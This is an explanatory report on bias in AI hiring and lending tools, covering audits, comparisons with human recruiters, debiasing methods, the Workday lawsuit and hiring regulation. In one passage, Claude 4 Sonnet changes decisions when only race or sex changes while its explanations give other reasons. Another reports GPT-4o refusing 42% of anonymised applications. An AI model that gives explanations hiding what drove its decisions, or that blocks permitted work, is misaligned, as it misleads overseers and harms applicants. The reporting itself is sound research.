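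If many women decide against getting the certificate, fewer female applicants will have it. An employer that expected women to be less qualified would then be right, partly because of its own decisions. More interviews alone wouldn't fix this, because they would confirm the difference. The employer would have to convince women that the certificate was worth getting, or cover its cost.

Discouragement can also make an unfair company look fairer. The company that invites 50 of 100 male applicants and 39 of 100 female applicants to interview just fails the four-fifths rule. If 25 of the women don't apply, including five whom the company would have invited, it invites 34 of the remaining 75. The women's rate rises from 78% to 91% of the men's, so the company passes, although it interviews fewer women.

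Expectations can also improve. *Study shows AI agent interviewers improve hiring retention in customer service jobs* reports that applicants interviewed by an AI were half as likely to report gender discrimination by the interviewer as those interviewed by a recruiter. These people had already applied, so the result doesn't show that AI interviews attract people who otherwise wouldn't apply. Applicants' beliefs about a process can also differ from how fair it is, so a company that corrects a biased model may keep losing applicants until they hear about the change and believe it.

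## How large is the effect compared with human decisions?

A biased model does more harm the more decisions it affects. But human recruiters also treat equally qualified applicants unequally, so the harm automation adds is the difference between what happens with the model and what would have happened without it.

Screening software is common in US hiring, but the usual figures don't show how much of it uses language models. Studies comparing AI with recruiters on real applicants have had mixed results. One commercial tool ranked women and minority applicants higher than recruiters did, while the Danish system that Kaya and Bogers studied would have selected women at a lower rate than recruiters did.

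### How many decisions involve software

Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. They add that by May 2023 a single supplier, HireVue, served more than 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) cites a lower estimate for US firms overall, more than half, and a range of 94% to 98% for the Fortune 500.

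At least some of these estimates go back to a 2021 report, from before ChatGPT, so they mostly describe older software. They also count employers rather than decisions, so a company that uses an algorithm to screen applicants for one job counts as much as a company that does so for every job.

The largest figure for applications comes from a lawsuit against Workday, which makes recruitment software. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and was turned down for all of them. He alleges that its AI discriminates by age, race and disability. Workday told the court that, since September 2020, "1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday." The judge called this a rough estimate that ignored the limits on who could join the case (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025).

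The figure covers all rejections on the platform, including those in which AI played no part. One of the disputed features, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job advertisement and rates the match from "low" to "strong". Employers can switch it off or ignore its ratings.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises filings in which Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software. Workday also says that, of the employers in the plaintiffs' declarations, 112 had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 had not. If so, about 18% had enabled it, which suggests that AI scored far fewer than 1.1 billion rejected applications. But Workday is arguing its own case, these employers are not a random sample of its customers, and the 112 may receive more applications than the others.

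Outside hiring, the volume is even less clear. Few lenders appear to let a language model decide on loans. For content moderation, a platform's total of automated removals wouldn't be enough to measure the harm, because it doesn't show how many of the removed posts were harmless or who wrote them.

### How to turn a gap into a number of callbacks

To estimate how many callbacks a group loses, multiply the gap by the number of applications from that group. Suppose employers receive 10 million applications, half from Black applicants and half from white applicants. The table applies four gaps from earlier audits to the 5 million applications from Black applicants:

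| Who decided | Gap in percentage points | Effect on Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2.12 for white names | 106,000 fewer callbacks |
| 108 large US companies | 2.1 for white names | 105,000 fewer callbacks |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 1.60 for Black names | 80,000 more callbacks |
| Gemma 3, on mortgages | 0.14 for white names | 7,000 fewer approvals |

These numbers are only as reliable as the audits behind them. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the plausible range is about 91,000 to 122,000. The Gemma 3 gap comes from a difference of two approvals in 1,500 pairs of applications, which is indistinguishable from zero. Multiplying that difference by 5 million gives a large number, but by a rough calculation the audit is compatible with anything from 37,000 fewer approvals to 24,000 more.

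The calculations can mislead even when the audit is sound. If employers have a fixed number of interview places, any callback that one group loses goes to the other. With a gap of 2.12 points, Black applicants then receive 53,000 fewer callbacks than they would under equal treatment, and white applicants receive 53,000 more. If one interview in ten leads to a job, about 5,300 jobs go to white applicants instead of Black applicants, and total employment stays the same.

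When the model only advises, the result depends on what recruiters do with its advice. If they follow it for half of the applications and decide the rest without bias, the gap falls from 2.12 points to 1.06. If they are biased in the same direction as the model, the gap falls by less.

Even with an accurate count of lost callbacks, we would not know how many automation caused. If the 108 companies had used GPT-3.5-turbo to make their decisions, the gap between white and Black applicants would have grown by 0.02 percentage points, or 1,000 callbacks in 5 million applications. That change is far smaller than the uncertainty in either audit. With GLM-5.1, Black applicants would have had the advantage instead of white applicants.

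This comparison is crude. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91% of candidates, while the companies contacted only about a quarter, so a Black name reduced an applicant's chances by roughly 2% with the model and 8% with the companies. Some of the companies were probably already using screening software. A fairer comparison would have people and AI judge the same applicants for the same jobs.

### What happened when AI and recruiters judged the same interviews

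Avery and colleagues ran such a comparison in the United States. They advertised jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators, and received 3,296 applications. They invited most applicants to a one-way interview, in which applicants recorded answers to set questions with no interviewer present. A commercial AI tool and professional recruiters separately scored the same 1,019 interviews.

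The researchers used the scores to work out whom each would have shortlisted. "Underrepresented minorities" here means mainly Black and Hispanic applicants:

| | Everyone interviewed | Recruiters' top 25% | AI's top 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 59% | 62.9% | 48.1% |
| Underrepresented minorities | 32% | 30.3% | 37.4% |

The AI's shortlist was more diverse, but the recruiters' shortlist was closer to the mix of people interviewed. Based on these shares, recruiters would have shortlisted women at about 85% of the men's rate, while the AI would have shortlisted men at about 64% of the women's rate, well below the four-fifths threshold. The AI's list may be the fairer one if the women gave better interviews. Otherwise, the tool replaced a modest advantage for men with a larger one for women.

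To find out whose judgement was better, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn about a year later. Applicants whose AI score was one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' scores. This favours the AI, though its scores explained only 2% of the variation in who found a new position. The outcome also depended on other employers, who may have preferences of their own. The AI's scores predicted success about equally well for men and women, but this does not show that the gap between the two groups' average scores was the right size.

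The recruiters also seem to have relied heavily on first impressions. Their scores for later questions correlated with their score for the first at above 0.80, while the AI's scores for different questions correlated with each other at 0.49 to 0.56.

But the new process lost many applicants before anyone scored them. When there was no interview, 85% of applicants confirmed that they were still interested. Only 68% of those invited to a live online interview took part, and 40% of those invited to a one-way interview completed it. Women were 5.1 points less likely than men to complete the one-way interview, although women and men were equally likely to continue when there was no interview. Whether AI or a person would assess the recording made no significant difference. An employer that adopted the whole process could therefore select more women because of the scoring, but lose some women who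 would have continued without a one-way interview.

### What happened when AI conducted the interview

In a much larger experiment, AI conducted some of the interviews, but people still made the decisions. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company that received 70,884 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Recruiters then reviewed every interview, along with a language and reasoning test.

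Applicants received an offer in 9.73% of cases after an AI interview and 8.70% after a human one, a difference of about ten offers per thousand applicants. Those interviewed by AI were also 17% more likely to be hired and still in the job a month later, so recruiters were not simply letting in weaker candidates. On average, the AI covered more of the required topics. In the same experiment, applicants reported gender discrimination about half as often after an AI interview (3.30%, compared with 5.98%), but we cannot tell from these reports whether equally able men and women received equal offers.

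In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (2025), Aka, Palikot and colleagues gave some recruiters a report on each candidate's AI interview, while others saw only the résumé and an automated résumé score. A hiring manager who didn't know which recruiter had chosen whom then interviewed the finalists. Of the finalists chosen with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of the others. Only 140 people reached this stage, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Two of the four researchers work for the company that sells the interviews.

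In their second experiment, the researchers ranked candidates by AI interview instead of résumé score. The third of candidates who gained most from the change had an average of 2.7 years' experience, while the third who lost most had 5.6 years and were older. This may be reasonable for a junior programming job, where a short résumé can hide real skill. But an employer that checked only sex and race would not notice a shift towards younger applicants.

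Overall rates can also hide such shifts. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes an audit of a partly automated public employment system, based on about 497,000 records of candidates and vacancies. The groups appeared to be treated equally overall, but there were disparities at some salary levels, in some age groups and among people who belonged to more than one group.

The design of the AI seems to matter more than whether a person or a machine does the screening. In the company records that Li, Raymond and Bergman studied, one algorithm selected a smaller share of Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did, and another selected a larger share.

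### Is one model easier to correct than thousands of managers?

The main worry about a shared model is that it repeats the same mistakes at every employer that uses it. People who favour automation reply that this uniformity makes the model's bias easier to find and fix.

The statistical part of that reply is sound. A bias of two percentage points is too small to detect in the roughly 150 applications from women that one manager might read. If a model screens 150,000 applications from each group and calls back about a quarter, chance would rarely produce a gap above 0.3 points, so the same bias would be easy to detect.

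A model is also easier to test with matched applications than a manager is. Pymetrics's models always gave the same answer to the same input, so one run of each test was enough. Language models can answer the same input differently from one run to the next, so an auditor has to repeat each test.

A company can also correct a faulty model more quickly and easily than it can change thousands of managers, because it can replace the model for every applicant at once. The exercises that Forscher and colleagues reviewed had little effect on people's behaviour, even when they lowered implicit bias scores.

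The size of this advantage depends on how soon the company finds and removes the bias. Suppose a group sends 5 million applications a year. If managers' bias lowered the group's callback rate by an average of one percentage point, the group would lose 50,000 callbacks a year. If a model's bias lowered the rate by two points, the group would lose 100,000 a year, but only 25,000 if the company removed the bias after three months. In the first year, the group would lose fewer callbacks with the model than with the managers if the company fixed the model in less than six months, and more if it took longer.

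The pymetrics records show that a company can test its models and still miss a problem. In a study funded by pymetrics, outside researchers found that the seven models they inspected had been trained to avoid adverse impact. The company also analyzed its overall results and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under US guidelines. The adverse impact appeared only when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately.

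There may also be no single model to correct. Workday says that two companies built the three disputed features, that the features were trained on different data, and that each customer configures them. If so, correcting one feature might leave the other two unchanged, and testing them at one employer might reveal little about how they work at another.

### Which data are missing

Each of the usual research methods leaves out part of the hiring process. Bommasani and colleagues explain that one employer's records cannot show whether other employers rejected the same person. A correspondence audit records how an employer responds, but not what its software recommended. Laboratory tests of a model's recommendations do not show what happens to real applicants.

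Even a company's full records may lack basic information about applicants. In the pymetrics data, sex was missing for 52% of applicants, and race for even more. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, so their expert did not analyse age, although more than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim. In 2025, the judge had suggested estimating age from graduation years or work experience.

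Some of the other missing information exists. Workday told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that it can see which customers have enabled AI features and, if a customer agrees, an applicant's match score. Researchers could combine those scores with the employers' decisions to calculate how often low-scoring applicants still got an interview, and whether that rate differed between groups.

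They still would not know what recruiters would have decided without the software. An employer could find out by hiding the score from recruiters for a random share of applications, much as Grimon and Mills gave social workers the algorithm's score for only some families. If women like Donna were invited less often when recruiters could see the score, but equally good men were not, the software would be the cause.

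## What reduces the harm, and who is legally responsible?

If such a trial showed that women were losing interviews because of the software, the employer could try removing names from applications or telling the model to ignore race and sex. A company with access to the model's internal numbers could also change how the model represents race and sex.

Removing names stops a model from reacting to them, but other details can still reveal a person's background. Telling a model not to discriminate has worked in simple tests but failed in more realistic ones. Editing the model's internal numbers was more reliable in a 2025 study, though it sometimes changed how many candidates the model accepted. In the United States, applicants can sue over a hiring tool's unequal results even if nobody intended them. In the best-known case, against Workday, the court has let the main claims proceed but has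 not decided whether the software discriminated.

### What removing names leaves behind

In their Japanese audit, Hoffstedde and colleagues used a free program to replace every name with a placeholder, which nearly eliminated the preference for women. But GPT-4o refused to assess 42% of these applications, apparently because the placeholder triggered its safety filter. An employer would have to send those applications to another model or to a person.

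A résumé without a name can still contain clues to the candidate's race. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added membership of a university's alumni technology network to anonymous résumés. The university was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly white (Georgetown or Emory). Both pairs are in the same two cities and have broadly similar academic standing. The models favoured candidates linked to the historically Black institutions.

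Race probably explains much of the gap, since it shrank when the researchers neutralised the models' internal information about race, which they had located using unrelated texts. The universities may also differ in other ways.

Removing Donna's name would not hide her two-year career break either. The employer could delete her job dates, but it would lose information about her experience. To check whether the results had become fairer, it would also need to record applicants' sex and race separately from the data it gives the model.

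### Why instructions failed in realistic tests

Karvonen and Marks also tested whether a warning against bias still works when a prompt resembles a real hiring task. They took 111 real résumés from IT workers and changed the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or white man or woman. They then asked GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller models whether to interview each candidate.

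Every prompt included one of four warnings, which ranged from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement of fairness principles. One warning also told the model not to favour disadvantaged groups.

When the models had little information about the employer, the gaps between groups were two percentage points or less. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11 in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini showed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

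In the realistic tests, the gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points when averaged over the four warnings, and 15 points for one combination of model, company and warning. Every gap favoured Black candidates over white candidates or women over men.

Asking the three commercial models to give a sentence or two of reasoning before answering removed the gap. But the gap returned when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, as a selective employer might.

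Karvonen and Marks tested whether the praise for varied backgrounds on Meta's careers page encouraged models to favour minority candidates. When they deleted those passages, the gaps stayed about the same size, and the gaps also appeared with a description of the software company Palantir. The cause remains unknown. More broadly, the researchers argue that a warning leaves information about race and sex in the model, and that nobody can write one that anticipates every combination of job, company and résumé.

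The simple test may also have made the warnings look more effective than they were. The four smaller models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates in that test, which left little room for a gap between groups. In the realistic test they accepted 40% to 83%, so more candidates were close enough to the cutoff for a slight preference to change the decision.

Reading a model's explanations would not have revealed the problem. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the candidate's race or sex changed, and none of its explanations mentioned either. According to those explanations, it accepted "Tamika Williams" because her skills from government work would transfer to a technology company. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mainly in government and the military.

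Hoffstedde and colleagues had little more success when they instructed models in Japanese to disregard the candidate's name and sex. They found no meaningful reduction overall in the preference for women, which fell by about a quarter in GPT-4o, a fifth in Gemini 2.5 Flash and half in DeepSeek-V3, but grew in Llama 3.3 70B.

Despite these failures, instructions sometimes help. When Bowen and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to use no bias, the gap in mortgage approvals disappeared. But an employer can't assume that an instruction will still work with a rewritten job advertisement just because it worked in a test.

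### Editing the model's internal numbers

In the numbers that a model uses to represent each word, Karvonen and Marks looked for the pattern that distinguishes texts about Black people from texts about white people, and did the same for men and women. They then adjusted the numbers while the model was working:

1. Give the model short invented scenarios about people from the two groups, and calculate the average internal numbers for each group.
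2. Use the difference between the averages to find a direction, *u*, along which the groups differ.
3. Find the midpoint, *b*, between the two groups' average positions on that direction.
4. Whenever the model reads a real application, move every word to the midpoint.

If *v* is the list of numbers for a word, and *u* has a length of 1, the new list is:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v · u is the word's position along the direction. Suppose texts about white people average 6 on the race direction and texts about Black people average 2. The midpoint is 4, so the edit moves a word at 5.5 or 2.5 to 4. It leaves the rest of the word's representation unchanged.

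The researchers made this change at every stage of processing in the four smaller models. The gaps usually fell below one percentage point and never exceeded 2.5, even when the only clue to race was a university. The change worked on real résumés even though the researchers had used invented scenarios to find the directions.

It also had side effects. This table shows each model's score on a test of general knowledge, and the share of candidates it accepted in the realistic test:

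| Model | Knowledge score before | Knowledge score after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the removal of bias, but that can't easily explain Gemma-3 12B's rise of 13.5 points. Even if its gaps by race and by sex had both been 12 points, raising everyone to the most favoured group's rate would have added only about 12 points to the average. The edit probably changed some decisions for other reasons, so an employer would need to check whether the model still picked suitable people.

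Most employers could not make this edit themselves, because companies that use GPT or Claude over the internet have no access to the models' internal numbers. They would depend on the developer to do it. The study covered only Black and white men and women as candidates for one type of job, without detailed job descriptions. It did not test age, although Bone and colleagues found a bias against older candidates in all ten models they tested.

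Earlier attempts were less successful. Karvonen and Marks cite Nguyen and Tan, who removed information about race from two small models. This roughly halved the bias but worked poorly when the prompt was reworded.

### When is an unequal result illegal?

US employment law distinguishes between disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex, and disparate impact, which means using a neutral rule that adversely affects a group.

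Suppose a company's software marks down applicants with a gap in their employment. The company interviews 50% of applicants without a gap and 15% of those with one. If 40% of the women and 10% of the men have gaps, it interviews 36% of the women and 46.5% of the men. The women's rate is 77% of the men's, below the four-fifths threshold, even though the software does not use applicants' sex.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law against job discrimination. In a Title VII lawsuit, the company could defend the rule despite that ratio by showing that the rule was related to the job and necessary for the business. Donna could still win by showing that the company had refused to adopt an equally good method with less impact on women.

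A model might also give Donna a 6 and Greg a 7 for the same application. This is different treatment in the everyday sense, but a legal claim of disparate treatment generally requires evidence that the employer meant to discriminate. Perhaps nobody at the company chose the bias or knew about it. Adverse-impact claims don't have this problem because they depend on results rather than motives.

Title VII protects men and white people too. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the US Supreme Court confirmed that members of majority groups do not have to meet a higher standard of proof. An employer whose model favours women or Black applicants, as many models in recent audits did, could therefore face a claim.

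An employer also cannot add points to one group's scores, because Title VII forbids adjusting the results of employment tests based on race or sex. Removing names avoids this problem because every application goes through the same process.

### Can the company that sells the software be liable?

Derek Mobley, who sued Workday in February 2023, is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. His résumé lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse, which could reveal his race and approximate age. He alleges that he applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. He also says that Hewlett Packard Enterprise rejected him for a job that required the same qualifications as the contract job he already had there.

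Workday argued that federal discrimination laws did not apply to it because it only supplied software. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The laws' definition of "employer" includes an employer's agent, and she held that a supplier can be an agent if employers hand over a traditional part of their role to it, such as rejecting applicants.

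If an employer used a spreadsheet to filter out applicants over 40, the spreadsheet's maker would not be liable, because its product took no part in choosing whom to hire. Mobley alleges that Workday's tools do take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

Lin reasoned that if suppliers could never be liable, a company could secretly design its software to reject graduates of historically Black colleges and sell it to employers who did not know. The employers would lack the intent needed for a claim of intentional discrimination, and the law would not cover the supplier. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, had already argued in April 2024 that Workday could be liable, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024).

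In the 2024 order, Lin ruled only partly in Mobley's favor. She rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency, because he had found the jobs himself. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, explaining that even if Workday knew its tools had unequal effects, that did not mean it intended them.

His adverse-impact claims on race, age and disability went ahead. To win them, he must show a significant disparity, identify a practice and prove that it caused the disparity. Lin found that more than 100 rejections, some outside business hours, made the claims plausible. At that stage, a judge assumes the facts in a complaint are true.

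The rejections are weaker evidence than they may seem. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that, according to plaintiffs citing a Workday witness, there were more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If each of Mobley's applications had that chance of success, the odds against 100 straight rejections would be about 2,700 to 1.

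But some applicants are rejected far more often than average because of their experience or the jobs they apply for. With so many people applying, some would have very long runs of rejections even without bias, so the plaintiffs need to compare groups of similar applicants.

### The June 2026 ruling

By 2026, three more plaintiffs had joined the case and added claims about sex discrimination and California law. On June 22, Lin let most of the new claims proceed. Workday had argued that California's discrimination law could not protect people who lived and applied for jobs outside the state. Lin rejected that argument because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday could be directly liable under that law for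 its own conduct, whether or not its customers were liable.

Lin also allowed a claim to proceed that the software could screen out people with disabilities through proxies. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives the example of employment gaps, which can follow an illness. A tool that penalised every gap would affect both Donna, whose gap came from caring for her parents, and someone who had been treated for cancer.

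She dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it, so she did not decide whether it had merit. Workday denies all the allegations. It says its tools assess only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions, and that it tests them for harm to protected groups.

### What the plaintiffs still have to prove

The court has not found that Workday's software is biased. In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for people over 40 to join the age claim together, and more than 15,000 have done so. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that the bar for this step is low, and that judges look more closely at the evidence later.

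That closer look is now due. In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger groups of applicants in claims about race, sex, age and disability. On November 10, Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the age group. She will hear both sides on March 9, 2027.

Bot Mutiny reports that Workday sees no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. Workday also argues that each employer's recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine Workday's role job by job. The plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on whether the software caused the rejections.

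Workday adds that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from employers that had switched on the disputed features and employers that had not. But people who join such a lawsuit have usually been turned down, so we cannot tell from their accounts whether the features made rejection more likely. To find out, someone would have to compare the success rates of similar applicants with the features on and off.

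If Lin breaks up the group, the applicants could still sue individually, but few people could afford to analyse a large company's software over one lost job. Keeping the group together would not prove discrimination, but it would let the applicants try to prove it jointly.

### Can applicants see what the software recorded?

In another lawsuit, the plaintiffs seek access to information rather than trying to prove bias. In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik filed a *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* against Eightfold AI, which sells software for ranking job candidates. The Act is a federal law that gives people rights over reports that companies compile about them, including the right to dispute mistakes.

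The plaintiffs suing Eightfold allege that it gathers data from sources such as social media profiles and gives applicants no chance to correct it (Bloomberg Government, *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants*, 2026). The software also allegedly labels people with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before anyone reads their applications (Akin, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use*, 2026).

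In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that it supplies software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency, the type of company the law covers (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026).

If the plaintiffs win, applicants could correct a wrong employment date or job title without having to prove discrimination. But a file would not necessarily reveal bias. Donna might learn that she scored 6 and find every fact in her file correct, without learning that Greg would have scored 7.

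### Rules written for hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have an independent auditor test certain automated hiring tools every year for differences by race and sex. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 per violation per day.

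The law has two large gaps. It sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. It also does not require auditors to test for age or disability bias, both of which are at issue in the Workday case.

Compliance also appears to be low. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study and found only 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. Some employers may not have used a tool that the law covered, but outsiders cannot tell, because employers decide for themselves whether the law applies. In December 2025, the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

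An audit that relies on one measure can also miss problems, though adding measures can raise false alarms. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) applied nine measures to invented candidates for five jobs. When the researchers changed personal details, the candidates' scores and shortlist places stayed within acceptable limits, but two ranking measures gave borderline warnings. One of these warnings also appeared for the neutral résumés, so it may have had nothing to do with bias.

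Mills reports that since October 1, 2026, employers in Connecticut cannot use AI's involvement as a defence against a discrimination claim.

Colorado's legislature passed a broader law in 2024, covering employment and lending. It would require developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and let people appeal some decisions. In 2025, legislators postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026.

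Under the European Union's AI Act, systems that evaluate job candidates are high-risk, as are most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Their developers must manage risks, check the quality of the data and design the systems so that people can oversee them. They must also help those people stay aware that they may rely too much on the system. Experiments suggest that this is hard even for trained professionals.

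The EU originally set August 2, 2026, as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. Legislators have been revising both the Colorado and EU timetables, so employers and lenders need to check the current texts before relying on the original dates.

### The dispute over adverse-impact liability

The US federal government has moved away from enforcing adverse-impact rules. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* reports that President Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to end inquiries based on adverse impact. The EEOC, which had supported Mobley's theory a year earlier, then decided to close its pending adverse-impact complaints by the end of September 2025.

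The order did not repeal Title VII, so applicants can still bring their own lawsuits, as Mobley has. But they have lost the help of an agency that could investigate for free and demand an employer's records. New York and New Jersey have meanwhile adopted their own adverse-impact rules.

Credit policy has shifted the same way. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing adverse impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending. The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that it allows adverse-impact claims.

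The Trump administration argues that adverse-impact liability pushes employers to balance their workforces by race to avoid lawsuits. Unequal results can come from real differences in experience or skills, so an employer could face an expensive case without having treated anyone unfairly. The employer may have a good defence, but adjusting its hiring to produce equal numbers could be cheaper than proving that defence in court.

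Supporters reply that a rule based only on intent would miss much of the harm software can do. A model has no motive for a court to examine, and the people who use it may sincerely believe in equal treatment. Applicants rarely know how a tool scored them, but employers and suppliers can test the tool. Liability gives those companies a reason to look for unfair patterns before someone sues.

The pymetrics records give some support to both sides. If the law required intent, Black applicants for the positions with adverse impact would have had little chance of winning a discrimination claim, since the company had tried to remove racial gaps from its models. Under adverse-impact rules, an employer might have had to show that the games helped to identify good workers. If they didn't, it would have been rejecting people for no good reason. If they did, it could have kept using them unless an equally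 good method with less adverse impact was available.
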